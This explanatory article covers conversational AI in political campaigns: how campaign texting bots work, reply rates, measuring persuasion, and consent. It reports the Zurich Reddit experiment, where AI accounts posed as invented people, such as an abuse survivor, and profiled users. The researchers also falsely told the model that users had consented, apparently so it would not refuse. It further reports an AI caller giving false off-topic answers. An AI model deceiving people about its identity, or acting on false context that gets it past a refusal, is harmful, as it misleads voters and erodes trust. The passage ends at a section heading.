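# Conversational AI in political campaigns: judging manipulation, consent, transparency and responsiveness

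## What political conversational AI is, and how its effects are counted

Conversational AI is software, built on a large language model, that replies to a person turn by turn in text or speech. Campaigns, parties and advocacy groups use their own systems to text or phone voters. Voters also ask general-purpose products such as ChatGPT political questions, and some operators run AI accounts on social media that pass as ordinary people. People dispute whether these systems serve or manipulate voters, and the dispute is hard to settle without some agreement on what the systems are and what a claim such as "it moved people three points" means.

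### How the software works

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit a vast body of existing text. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. Without this second step, the model might continue a question instead of answering it. Nobody writes the replies in advance. Two people who ask the same thing may get different answers, and the operator cannot list everything the system might produce.

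An operator steers the model largely through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. The software places it before every conversation, and the user does not normally see it. A campaign's system prompt might set out the candidate's positions on housing and schools, ask for short and polite replies, and name subjects to avoid. It might also set a goal, such as winning the person over or finding out how they mean to vote. The operator can change all later conversations by editing a few lines.

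These instructions add to what the model learned in training rather than replacing it, though vendors' descriptions can obscure this. Deseret News (2026) described Convos, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, as using models "trained entirely on" a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points. Yet in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, from July 2026, the company's co-founder Tom Carroll promised replies in any language. No campaign website holds enough text to teach a model every language. The operator most likely gives a general-purpose model approved documents and instructs it to answer from them. If so, the model can still go beyond those documents and get things wrong.

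An advertisement or a mass text gives its whole audience one message, or one of a handful of versions, while a conversational system replies to what each person writes. Someone who doubts the candidate's tax plan can say so and get a reply about the tax plan, and the reply after that will depend on what they write next. The exchange can also run for weeks. Carroll told Deseret News that anyone who gets a text from Convos can write back to the number at any time until the campaign ends. The system also keeps a record, so its operator may have a person's worry about hospitals in their own words, next to a phone number, while an advertiser has to infer it from other data. *Dark Cycles* (Ben-David and Carmi, 2025), a study of a bot that Benjamin Netanyahu's campaign ran in Israel in 2019, singles out long two-way contact as the difference from targeted advertising, because it gives the operator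 better data on a voter's views and a way to call on that voter later. Ben-David and Carmi add that these exchanges happen in private channels, where rivals, journalists and regulators rarely see them.

### From scripted bots to the 2026 midterms

The first chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, dates from 1966, but bots came to electoral politics much later. Volunteers for Hillary Clinton built a get-out-the-vote bot for Facebook's Messenger within days during the 2016 election, the first in which Messenger bots played a part, according to VentureBeat's *Sorted.ai's Messenger bots to target progressive voters in 2018 midterms* (2017). Such bots followed scripts built from keyword triggers and structured message paths, as Campaigns & Elections' *Building 1-to-1 supporter relationships with A.I* explains. A user who typed "health care" got the paragraph filed under it. Netanyahu's bot worked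 mostly through buttons, and when Ben-David and Carmi tried to start a conversation themselves, it always replied that it would be in touch soon. By Mark Kelly's 2020 Senate campaign in Arizona, the software could match differently worded questions to the same intent, according to VentureBeat's *How Mark Kelly used conversational AI to help win a Senate seat*. Language models then made it possible to answer without a script. In December 2023 an AI caller named Ashley phoned thousands of Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress. Tong and Coster (2023), in *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller*, report that it used no canned or pre-recorded responses. The following month a super PAC (a committee that raises money to support a candidate from outside the campaign) launched Dean.Bot, which answered questions in an imitation of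 the presidential candidate Dean Phillips's voice. In Tokyo an avatar of the candidate Takahiro Anno answered 8,600 voter questions in 2024, according to Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes the American cases from that cycle as firsts that attracted attention, some of them publicity stunts.

By the 2026 US midterms, competing vendors were selling the technique. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that before the state's April election, an outside group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 wrote back to its virtual assistant. Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025; it was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July, Carroll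 told NPR. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI", but he had it text voters to make more of them feel heard. Nobody has a good count of how many campaigns do this, partly because vendors' clients prefer not to talk about it.

### Three settings

A campaign assistant is a conversational AI run by or for a candidate, party or advocacy group to talk with voters or supporters. Its operator writes the system prompt, chooses whom to contact and keeps the record. In almost all cases a person still writes and sends the opening text, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR, and the model takes over once somebody replies. Whether recipients know they are talking to a machine depends on what the operator tells them. The candidate may not control the operator. The group Defend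 Our Courts ran the Wisconsin system with Convos to help the liberal judge Chris Taylor, and a spokesperson for Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control what outside groups did. The company that supplies the underlying model can also restrict its use. Dean.Bot ran on OpenAI's software, whose terms forbade political campaigning, and OpenAI cut off the developer within about a week of the launch, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*.

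A general assistant is a conversational AI that a company offers to the public for all purposes, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The person starts the conversation and knows that a machine is answering. The company controls the training and the standing instructions, and neither the user nor the campaigns can normally see much of either. Politics makes up a small share of the use, but the user base is very large. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults use chatbots to get news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% use them for information about that year's elections, most of whom had looked for information about candidates or issues. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October.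 Some users also ask which candidate to choose, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes. Eight per cent of American adults is over 20 million people, compared with the 10,000 or so who wrote back in Wisconsin, which suggests that far more political conversation with AI takes place on general assistants than on systems that campaigns run.

A covert account is an AI-run account or persona that passes as an ordinary person. Only the operator knows that it is AI-run, and outsiders often cannot tell who the operator is. The practice is older than language models. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) traces it from early bots that faked grassroots support to newer ones built to look and act like real people while spreading propaganda. An automated account is covert only if the people who encounter it take it for a person. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots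 and Online Political Communication* (2024) points out that social bots also do harmless work, such as distributing news articles.

A voter may get nearly identical paragraphs on rent control from a campaign's texting number, from ChatGPT and from a friendly stranger on a forum, since the same model could be writing all three. But the voter has very different grounds for discounting each one.

### Who is on the other end, and what the operator wants

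Campaigns sort people into supporters, who favour the candidate, party or cause before the conversation starts; opponents, who favour the other side; and the undecided. They usually base these labels on their own data or guesswork, so some people labelled undecided will already have made up their minds.

Operators want either to persuade these people or to mobilise them. Persuasion means changing what a person thinks, by fair means or unfair. Mobilisation means getting someone who already agrees to act, by voting, donating, signing or recruiting others. Campaigns try to persuade opponents and the undecided, but mostly want action from supporters, whose views need less changing. One system can do both in turn. Ben-David and Carmi documented how Netanyahu's bot asked users how they intended to vote. In the last days of each campaign, it went back only to the research account that had declared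 support, and asked the account's owner to phone strangers and read from a script.

In the United States, researchers can measure mobilisation with official voter files, which are public and show who voted, though not for whom. In a trial reported in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020), a reminder to vote that included polling places and hours raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points among users of Resistbot, a political chatbot from before the language-model era. To measure persuasion, researchers generally have to ask people what they think and trust the answers.

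### Counting an effect

A hypothetical campaign texts 100,000 people and gets 1,000 conversations, roughly the Wisconsin rate. Afterwards, 48% of the people who talked to its assistant say they will vote for the candidate, compared with 40% of those who never replied. This eight-point gap is weak evidence that the assistant persuaded anyone, because people who answer a campaign's text probably liked the candidate better to begin with.

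A randomised experiment removes that problem. As each of the 1,000 people replies, software randomly assigns them to one of two groups. Half have the conversation about the candidate. The other half, the control group, have one of the same length about something unrelated, such as the county's parks. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else, including things nobody measured. The campaign then asks everyone the same question.

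| | Talked about the candidate | Talked about parks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Will vote for the candidate | 240 | 225 |
| Share | 48% | 45% |

The treatment effect is the difference between the two shares in percentage points, found by subtracting 45% from 48% to get 3. A vendor might describe the same 15 people as "7% more support", because 48% is almost 7% higher than 45% in relative terms.

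Fifteen people could be luck. A confidence interval shows how much luck might matter. For two shares, the usual 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 500 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 500) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

That gives an interval of 3 points plus or minus about 6.2, or −3.2 to +9.2. If the campaign repeated the trial many times and drew an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. This one includes zero, so the campaign cannot tell from its 1,000 conversations whether the assistant won votes, lost votes or had no effect. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so the campaign would need 16,000 participants to cut it to a quarter, about 1.5 points either way. A vendor's pilot with a few hundred users therefore provides little evidence either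 way.

Opinion polls carry the same kind of uncertainty. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults and reports a margin of error of plus or minus 4.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula for a simple random sample of that size gives about 3 points. The extra point probably comes from weighting, which pollsters use to correct for a sample that does not match the population.

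Many persuasion studies ask people for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, then report the change in the average. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide that change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. For example, if five people give ratings of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, the average is 50. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from 50, which is about 21. A 3-point rise in the average is then 0.14 standard deviations. If the answers were closer together, the same rise would equal more standard deviations.

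Points on a rating scale are easy to mistake for percentage points of the vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large experiments, report that conversations in one experiment raised support for a candidate by 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. They also report that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an average rating can rise by 2 points when everybody warms slightly to the candidate and nobody changes their vote.

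A study's setting matters as much as its units. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, assign them to conversations at random and ask about their views. A field experiment, such as the Resistbot trial, randomises within a real campaign or people's ordinary use of a product. Vargiu and Nai caution that outside controlled studies, people can ignore a chatbot and other messages compete for their attention. In the invented campaign, even a true effect of 3 points among the 1,000 people who talked would mean 30 votes out of 100,000 people texted.

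### The order of the checks

It is best to start judging a political conversational AI system by establishing who speaks through it, to whom and why, because the other answers depend on this. Consent comes next, meaning what people agreed to when they gave their number and whether that covers a conversation the campaign stores. Then comes disclosure, meaning whether people learn that they are talking to a machine, who runs it and what it is for. With these facts, one can ask whether the system persuades people by giving them reasons they can weigh or manipulates them by bypassing their judgement. Measurement starts with how far conversations change views and how many of the system's claims are true, then turns to the effect on existing supporters, and then to how much of the effect remains in ordinary use. The next question is whether the operator uses what people say to adapt the campaign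 to their views or to bring their views into line with the campaign. General assistants and covert accounts also need outside checks, because their operators seldom hand over the instructions or records.

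## Describing a campaign's system: who speaks, to whom and why

Judging a campaign assistant starts with a written description of it. One page is enough to cover the sponsor, the vendor, the voice the system uses, the people it contacts, its goal, the material the model may draw on and what the operator records. A party official can fill in the page from contracts and software settings. A journalist or regulator has to rely on vendors' marketing, press reports and the texts the system sends, and should write "unknown" where these sources don't give an answer.

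The sponsor pays for the system and decides what it is for. The vendor supplies and runs the software, sometimes with partners. For example, IONCandidate, a campaign texting product released in June 2026, combines an AI system from one company, aKillion, with a text-messaging platform from another, Subtext. A campaign may also send from several phone numbers or through several vendors at once. In *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* (2026), Carroll, the Convos co-founder, points out that a voter may opt out of texts from one number and still get them from another. The description should therefore list every number and vendor.

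The voice is the character the model writes as. In Wisconsin it was a "virtual assistant". A phone system called Jennifer, which phoned Silicon Valley voters for the congressional candidate Peter Dixon in 2024, introduced itself as "an artificial intelligence volunteer", according to Dawn's *AI bot 'Jennifer' calling California voters for Congress hopeful*. IONCandidate replies as the candidate. The choice of voice is likely to affect how voters take a mistake. If a virtual assistant wrongly says that the candidate will oppose a toll road, voters are likely to see a software error, whereas the same claim made in the first person under the candidate's name looks like a promise.

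A description of the system should give the number of people contacted rather than the number of texts, along with the label the sponsor gave those people, such as supporter or undecided. It should also record both the goal the sponsor states in public and what the sponsor tells the model to do. A sponsor may sincerely want to inform voters and also want them to choose its candidate. The system prompt and the metric the sponsor uses to judge the vendor's work are the best evidence of which aim takes priority when the two conflict.

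The last two entries cover the source material the system uses and the data it keeps afterwards. The source material might be a website, a voting record or a list of approved answers, and the entry should include what the model does when a question falls outside it. The stored data might be only a list of who replied, or the full text of every conversation with labels attached.

Recipients can rarely work any of this out for themselves. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland and gets up to five political texts a day. Even when an AI claims to give her good information, she said, "I really have no idea who's on the other side".

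### From contact list to follow-up

A texting campaign begins with a list of phone numbers, which the sponsor usually matches to voter records to choose whom to contact. (The consent check covers whether the owners of those numbers agreed to these uses.) The sponsor then gives the vendor its material. Convos clients, for example, supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

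The next step is the first message, which Convos calls a starter text. A person usually writes it, even when software sends it. Carroll told NPR that the era of the long political text is over, and his company advises campaigns to say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. The question is meant to get a reply, because the model can take up the conversation only after the recipient answers.

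Voters reply to campaign texts for different reasons. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll describes one voter asking for a polling place, another challenging a policy, and a third asking for the texts to stop without using the standard keyword. Occasionally a reply raises a safety concern. Software that only recognises "STOP" will miss "please lose this number", and Convos says its system can recognise such requests from context. A reviewer can test that claim in a few minutes with a dozen differently worded requests to stop.

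If the reply is a question, the model answers it from the campaign's material. Convos does this within 30 seconds. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, uses only the client's data. However, CBS News reports that campaigns' texting agents run on the same kind of technology as those products, with approved material loaded in. Agents built this way can still give answers that stray from that material.

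The software then tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support, according to *The Impact*, the newsletter of MFStrategies, a Democratic consulting firm that offers its clients access to Convos under the product's earlier name, PubSent. If a voter writes, "She's fine on schools but my mother waited nine months for a specialist," the system might record health care as the topic, frustration as the sentiment and weak support for the candidate. These labels are guesses, and the level of support could easily be wrong. Collecting such records was part of the product's purpose from early on. When Carroll asked people to test PubSent, he described it as an agent for "Gathering Public Sentiment" and hoped it would one day constantly measure the "pulse of constituents".

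The system can follow up either by passing the conversation to a member of staff or by asking the person to do something, such as donate, volunteer, come to an event or vote. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, argues, without giving figures, that such a request is far more likely to succeed after a few friendly exchanges than in the first message. If campaigns follow his advice, the opening text will reveal little about what the operator eventually wants, so a description of the system also needs to include the final request.

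The description also needs to say how many staff are available to take over conversations. Subtext says IONCandidate sends sensitive or complex conversations to a human when needed, but also that the product requires no "manual oversight". A campaign that relies on the claim about oversight may have nobody ready when a conversation needs a human.

### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

The best-documented case of 2026 is the April election for a ten-year seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in which the liberal Chris Taylor defeated the conservative Maria Lazar. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he turned to Convos after seeing that, less than two months before the vote, most residents did not know whom to support. In 2025, his group raised $5 million to support three justices in Pennsylvania's court elections.

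One of the Wisconsin texts read, "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" The sender called itself a virtual assistant and invited people to reply at any time before the polls. An auditor could mostly fill in the seven entries from Wisconsin Public Radio and Deseret News, but would still have questions about each entry.

| Entry | Wisconsin, 2026 | What an auditor would ask next |
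| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Defend Our Courts, an outside group | Who funded the texts? |
| Vendor | Convos | Whose language model did it use? |
| Voice | A "virtual assistant" | Did every first text say so? |
| People contacted | More than 1.1 million voters, labelled undecided | What data put them in that group? |
| Goal | To help voters "make an informed decision", and to help Taylor win | What did the system prompt tell the model to aim for? |
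| Material | Taylor's voting history and policy positions, plus election details | Who approved changes during the campaign? |
| Record | Convos can report common questions, concerns and frustrations | Who kept the conversations after election day? |

Wisconsin had 3,933,068 active registered voters in November 2024, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief Wisconsin* (2026). If all the people the group texted as "undecided" were among them, they made up about 28% of the state's active voters.

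More than 10,000 of the people contacted responded, or a little over 0.9%. Wisconsin Public Radio counts people who responded, while Deseret News counts conversations, more than 10,000 of them in less than three weeks. These are probably the same figure, but not every response is a conversation. Someone who writes "STOP", or who asks "who is this?" and ignores the answer, has responded, but few people would call that a conversation. An operator who reports a number like this should say which replies it includes.

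Deseret News presents the Convos system as having helped Taylor win, but her wide margin of victory is poor evidence for that because she also had far more money than Lazar. The Badger Project's *Final report top donors to Wisconsin Supreme Court candidate Chris Taylor* (2026) put her fundraising at nearly $5.6 million and Lazar's at about $900,000. Only a randomised comparison could show what effect the texts had, and neither news report mentions one.

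In the 2023 election for the same court, a coalition of more than 40 progressive groups canvassed in the usual way, by door and phone. America Votes (2023), which led the coalition, reported that 535,000 door knocks and 678,000 phone calls produced more than 136,000 conversations. That is about 11 conversations per 100 attempts, roughly twelve times the Wisconsin texting rate. But the door knocks and calls required a great many people, and AI texting is appealing because it requires so few.

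### Other campaigns

Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia was much smaller, and the technology was an awkward fit for it because Parsi had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. Parsi, an underdog against the Republican incumbent Riley Moore, told CBS News that using chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He said his goal was to make people feel heard, which is closer to listening than to persuasion. CBS News notes that such systems record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds, so an auditor would want to check whether his system prompt matched that goal.

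Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, which often comes up alongside these cases, used an Instagram bot that belongs with the scripted systems of earlier years. His digital consultant, Gabriella Zutrau, describes it in Campaigns & Elections' *How an Instagram Chatbot Helped Mamdani's Mayoral Campaign*. The bot ran on Manychat, a tool that many Instagram creators use to send links to followers. If a user commented with a trigger word, the bot sent a link by direct message. Another set sequence asked for an email address and added it to the campaign's database. Nothing in Zutrau's account requires a language model to write replies, although Deseret News writes that Mamdani used "AI chatbots" to organise volunteers and attract influencers.

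The bot was still useful to the campaign. Over two months it sent more than 77,000 messages and brought in more than 20,000 clicks, and the email sequence collected over 3,000 addresses in a few weeks. All of this cost $318. Zutrau puts the cost at just over 3 cents per "acquisition", which implies about 10,000 acquisitions and matches neither the clicks nor the addresses. She also points out, in the bot's favour, that the users contacted the campaign first and that the campaign had not bought their numbers from a data broker.

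These examples give a skewed picture of who uses the technology. Experts told NPR that Republicans are adopting AI faster than Democrats, yet most of the campaigns that reporters have been able to name, including Taylor's supporters and Parsi, are on the Democratic side or to the left. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, said clients keep quiet because some want to protect a "secret sauce" and because nobody yet knows how the public will judge the tool.

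### How many people reply

Vendors report widely varying reply rates, and some of these rates seem inconsistent with the vendors' own totals. Santalucia told NPR that about 5–10% of people respond to texts. He also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8 to 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

Both statements could be true, because one person may get several texts. If Vector Political texted each person five times, its 2.5 million messages went to 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would be a 5% reply rate. If it texted each person ten times, the rate would be 10%. The firm might also count a "STOP" as a response but not as a conversation. A campaign that expects a 5–10% response rate from a single round of texts is likely to be disappointed.

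The launch statement for IONCandidate has a similar problem. Subtext advertises a "peak 4.77% response rate", nearly five times what it calls the industry standard, which would put that standard at about 1%. Its only example is a campaign that sent nearly 71,000 texts and had a 2% response rate. Subtext says nearly 14% of the people who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions in total. But 2% of 71,000 is about 1,420 people, and 14% of those is about 200 donors, who would have made at least 200 contributions. The figures fit if Subtext counted only about 820 people as having engaged, but then it used two different definitions of a response in one paragraph.

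Missey's article gives a still higher reply rate, describing the difficulty of handling 20,000 replies to a message sent to 100,000 people. He offers these numbers as an illustration and does not claim to have measured them. The 20% rate is about 20 times what his own company's system got in Wisconsin.

### Arguments inside the trade

People who sell campaign technology disagree about whether this is worth doing. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, told NPR that generative AI will make campaigns more interactive and responsive, and lets them "do more with less". Carroll calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". Aaron Sheeks, who runs aKillion, says he wants to give the microphone back to the voter. These claims have some merit, because a voter with a question about a school levy has rarely been able to get an answer from a campaign at eleven at night, and a candidate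 for a minor office may have nobody to answer it at any hour. Santalucia says that some people talk to his firm's agent for hours, and that 10–20% of those who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. Long conversations suggest that some people find them interesting, but they could also be arguments or attempts to make the bot say something silly.

Jessica Alter, whose non-profit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that political texting can be saved. She told NPR that it used to work until campaigns overused it. She concedes that texts can still raise turnout and that AI might help with that, but she thinks AI is better used to find new ways to reach people than to rescue "channels that people already hate". The low reply rates are consistent with her view but don't prove it, since a 1% rate may still be good value if each conversation costs very little.

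Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of Scale to Win, which provides organising and fundraising technology to progressives, thinks the risks of campaign chatbots outweigh the benefits. He told NPR that a chatbot may give false information and that people can lead one to say "some pretty horrific things", which is worse if it speaks as the candidate. Josh Justice of the texting company Peerly would use AI only to analyse data and guide volunteers. He considers it unethical to have AI write to voters, an objection tied to the industry's dispute over disclosure. Like the defenders of AI texting, who stand to gain from it, both men have a commercial interest, because their companies offer older ways of reaching voters and could lose business to it.

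Evidence does support Rifkin on false information, though. Before the 2024 elections, the Associated Press tested Ashley, the AI caller used by Shamaine Daniels's campaign. Swenson, in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*, reports that it answered questions about the candidate's positions clearly and accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. This was one test of an early system, and models have improved a great deal since, but it does show that off-topic questions are a place to look for errors. A vendor's demonstration will stick to the approved subjects, while voters will ask about the opponent, the weather and whether their cousin can vote after moving house, and a wrong answer to that last question could keep someone from voting.

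Carroll accepts part of the criticism, writing that in heated races a rushed answer can do more damage than no answer. He recommends that campaigns decide, before sending any texts, who is responsible for each kind of reply and which replies a person must see. A reviewer can ask for that plan and for an example of a conversation that the system handed over to a person.

### The example campaign

Calculations from here on use the invented campaign from the previous section, which texts 100,000 people once each and has 1,000 conversations, one for every reply. Its 1% reply rate is close to the Wisconsin result, Vector Political's totals and the standard that Subtext's comparison implies. Other published reply rates would give very different numbers.

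| Where the rate comes from | Rate | Conversations per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector Political's totals, per text | 0.8–1.2% | 800–1,200 |
| Wisconsin texts, 2026 | about 0.9% | about 900 |
| IONCandidate's worked case | 2% | 2,000 |
| IONCandidate's peak | 4.77% | 4,770 |
| Vector Political's stated range | 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 |
| Door knocks and calls, Wisconsin 2023, per attempt | about 11% | about 11,000 |
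| Missey's illustration | 20% | 20,000 |

At 7%, within Vector Political's stated range, the campaign would have 7,000 conversations. If one in 20 needed a member of staff, staff would take over 350 conversations instead of 50, perhaps within a day or two of the texts going out. The campaign would also hold seven times as many records of what people had told it.

The campaign's own experiment would be far more informative with 7,000 people than with 1,000. With 1,000 people split into two groups, a measured effect of 3 points had an uncertainty of about 6.2 points either way. With 7,000, the uncertainty falls to about 2.3 points. The same 3-point result would then have an interval of roughly 0.7 to 5.3, and the campaign could reasonably conclude that the conversations had won some votes. If the true effect were 3 points and everyone who replied talked about the candidate, the conversations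 would win 210 votes instead of 30.

This assumes that the extra people who reply are like the first 1,000, and they may not be. A campaign can raise its reply rate by texting more of its own supporters, who are more likely to answer but whose votes it already has. It can also keep texting until people respond. If it sent five messages to each of the 100,000 people and 7,000 eventually replied, it could truthfully advertise a reply rate of 7%, or 1.4% per text. Some of those 7,000 would be asking it to stop.

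## Checking what people consented to

A phone number on a campaign's list is weak evidence of what its owner agreed to. The owner may have separately accepted or refused contact from the campaign, conversation with a machine, attempts at persuasion, and the recording and reuse of their political opinions.

People often want one part of a campaign's contact with them but not the others. A voter may welcome a text with the address of a polling place but resent a pitch for the candidate in the same message. Someone who enjoys arguing about rent control with a chatbot may not want the campaign to store the argument with their address. People can also consent to a conversation without knowing who the other party is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of experiments on persuasion, all participants gave informed consent, but the experimenters did not tell them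 whether their partner was human or AI.

### What makes consent valid

Consent usually has to meet four conditions. It must be informed, so the person knows what they are agreeing to, and free, so they can refuse without losing something they need. It must also be specific to the use in question and revocable, meaning they can withdraw it later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes all four.

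Suppose a woman entered her name and mobile number in a form labeled "Get updates" on a candidate's website in 2018. Eight years later she gets a text asking which issue matters most to her, and when she replies, a language model continues the conversation. She agreed to contact from that candidate, but not from any allied group the candidate has since given the list to. She can't have knowingly agreed to talk with a machine of this kind, because campaigns had nothing like it in 2018. It is less clear whether she agreed to be persuaded. Anyone who signs up for a politician's updates expects one-sided messages and requests for money, but probably not a system that asks about her doubts and answers each one. The form also didn't mention keeping a record of her opinions.

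A voter who fills in a campaign's form consents freely if nothing depends on it, and less freely if she has to fill it in to attend a public meeting. She can revoke part of that consent by replying "STOP", which should end the texts, but anything she wrote about her local hospital stays in the database unless somebody deletes it.

A voter partly renews her consent by writing back, since she chooses to have the exchange and can end it when she likes. But her reply can cover only what she knows when she sends it. If the opening text names the sponsor and tells her that software will answer, her reply is reasonable evidence that she accepts the conversation, though not that she accepts the storage of what she says.

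### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known case of AI persuasion without consent, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used covert accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. They did this between November 2024 and March 2025. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

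The team described its method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. One version saw only the post. Another also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third imitated the forum's style. The accounts waited a random time before replying, typically about 15 minutes.

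Some of the accounts posted under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists examples including a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released and found that 657 of them (42.9%) claimed a personal identity, such as a race, a job or an experience. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments, then checked a sample of 100 for this category and found no systematic errors.

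Users did not know that they were in an experiment, that a machine had written the comments, that the personal stories were false or that a model had profiled some users. In their instructions to that model, which 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers wrote that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though the users had done neither. The researchers may have included this claim to keep the model from refusing the task.

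People on this forum had agreed to some persuasion, because they ask strangers there to change their minds. The researchers relied on that, calling it "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". But the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so users had invited arguments only from people. Posting in public also doesn't mean agreeing that someone may estimate your ethnicity and politics to choose arguments for you.

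In their message to the moderators, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. If they did, somebody on the team read the statutory rape story and approved it. The draft also reported that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*.

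Their best argument was that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Paid volunteers who know they are being watched may behave differently from people arguing on a forum at home. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers whose work appears in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, accept that some studies have to hide their exact purpose, but think researchers should still tell people at the start that they are taking part in research and get their consent to the use of their data. This is workable for AI persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers told participants at the start that they might see persuasive information, but didn't point it out when it appeared. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suggested an approach borrowed from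 the ethicist Sissela Bok, in which researchers ask the forum in advance whether it would accept deceptive posts for research in general, and keep the details secret. The reader suspected that the members would have refused, but said that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask.

The results also weaken the case for the profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, because it made no detectable difference. Comments written with the poster's personal details earned deltas 18% of the time (95% interval 13% to 25%), compared with 17% (12% to 23%) for comments written from the post alone. Both rates were far above the draft's 3% figure for human commenters, but that comparison was not randomised, and the team had to drop more than half of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted.

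The moderators learned of the experiment on March 17, 2025, and told their users on April 26. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning but initially declined to stop publication, calling the risks minimal. It later promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities before any experiment. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation.

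Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced legal demands and said the company had banned the accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then issued a fuller apology, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit told the same outlet that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. The researchers said that users never voiced a suspicion.

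Even if the university was right that the risk was minimal, that would not have settled the question of consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that study participants provide a service and that researchers owe them information about the risks, however low. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed out that even members who never encountered one of the accounts may be harmed, because they may stop trusting that they are arguing with other people. Individual consent forms would not address that harm, which is why Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that researchers also consult the community.

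### American rules on calls and texts

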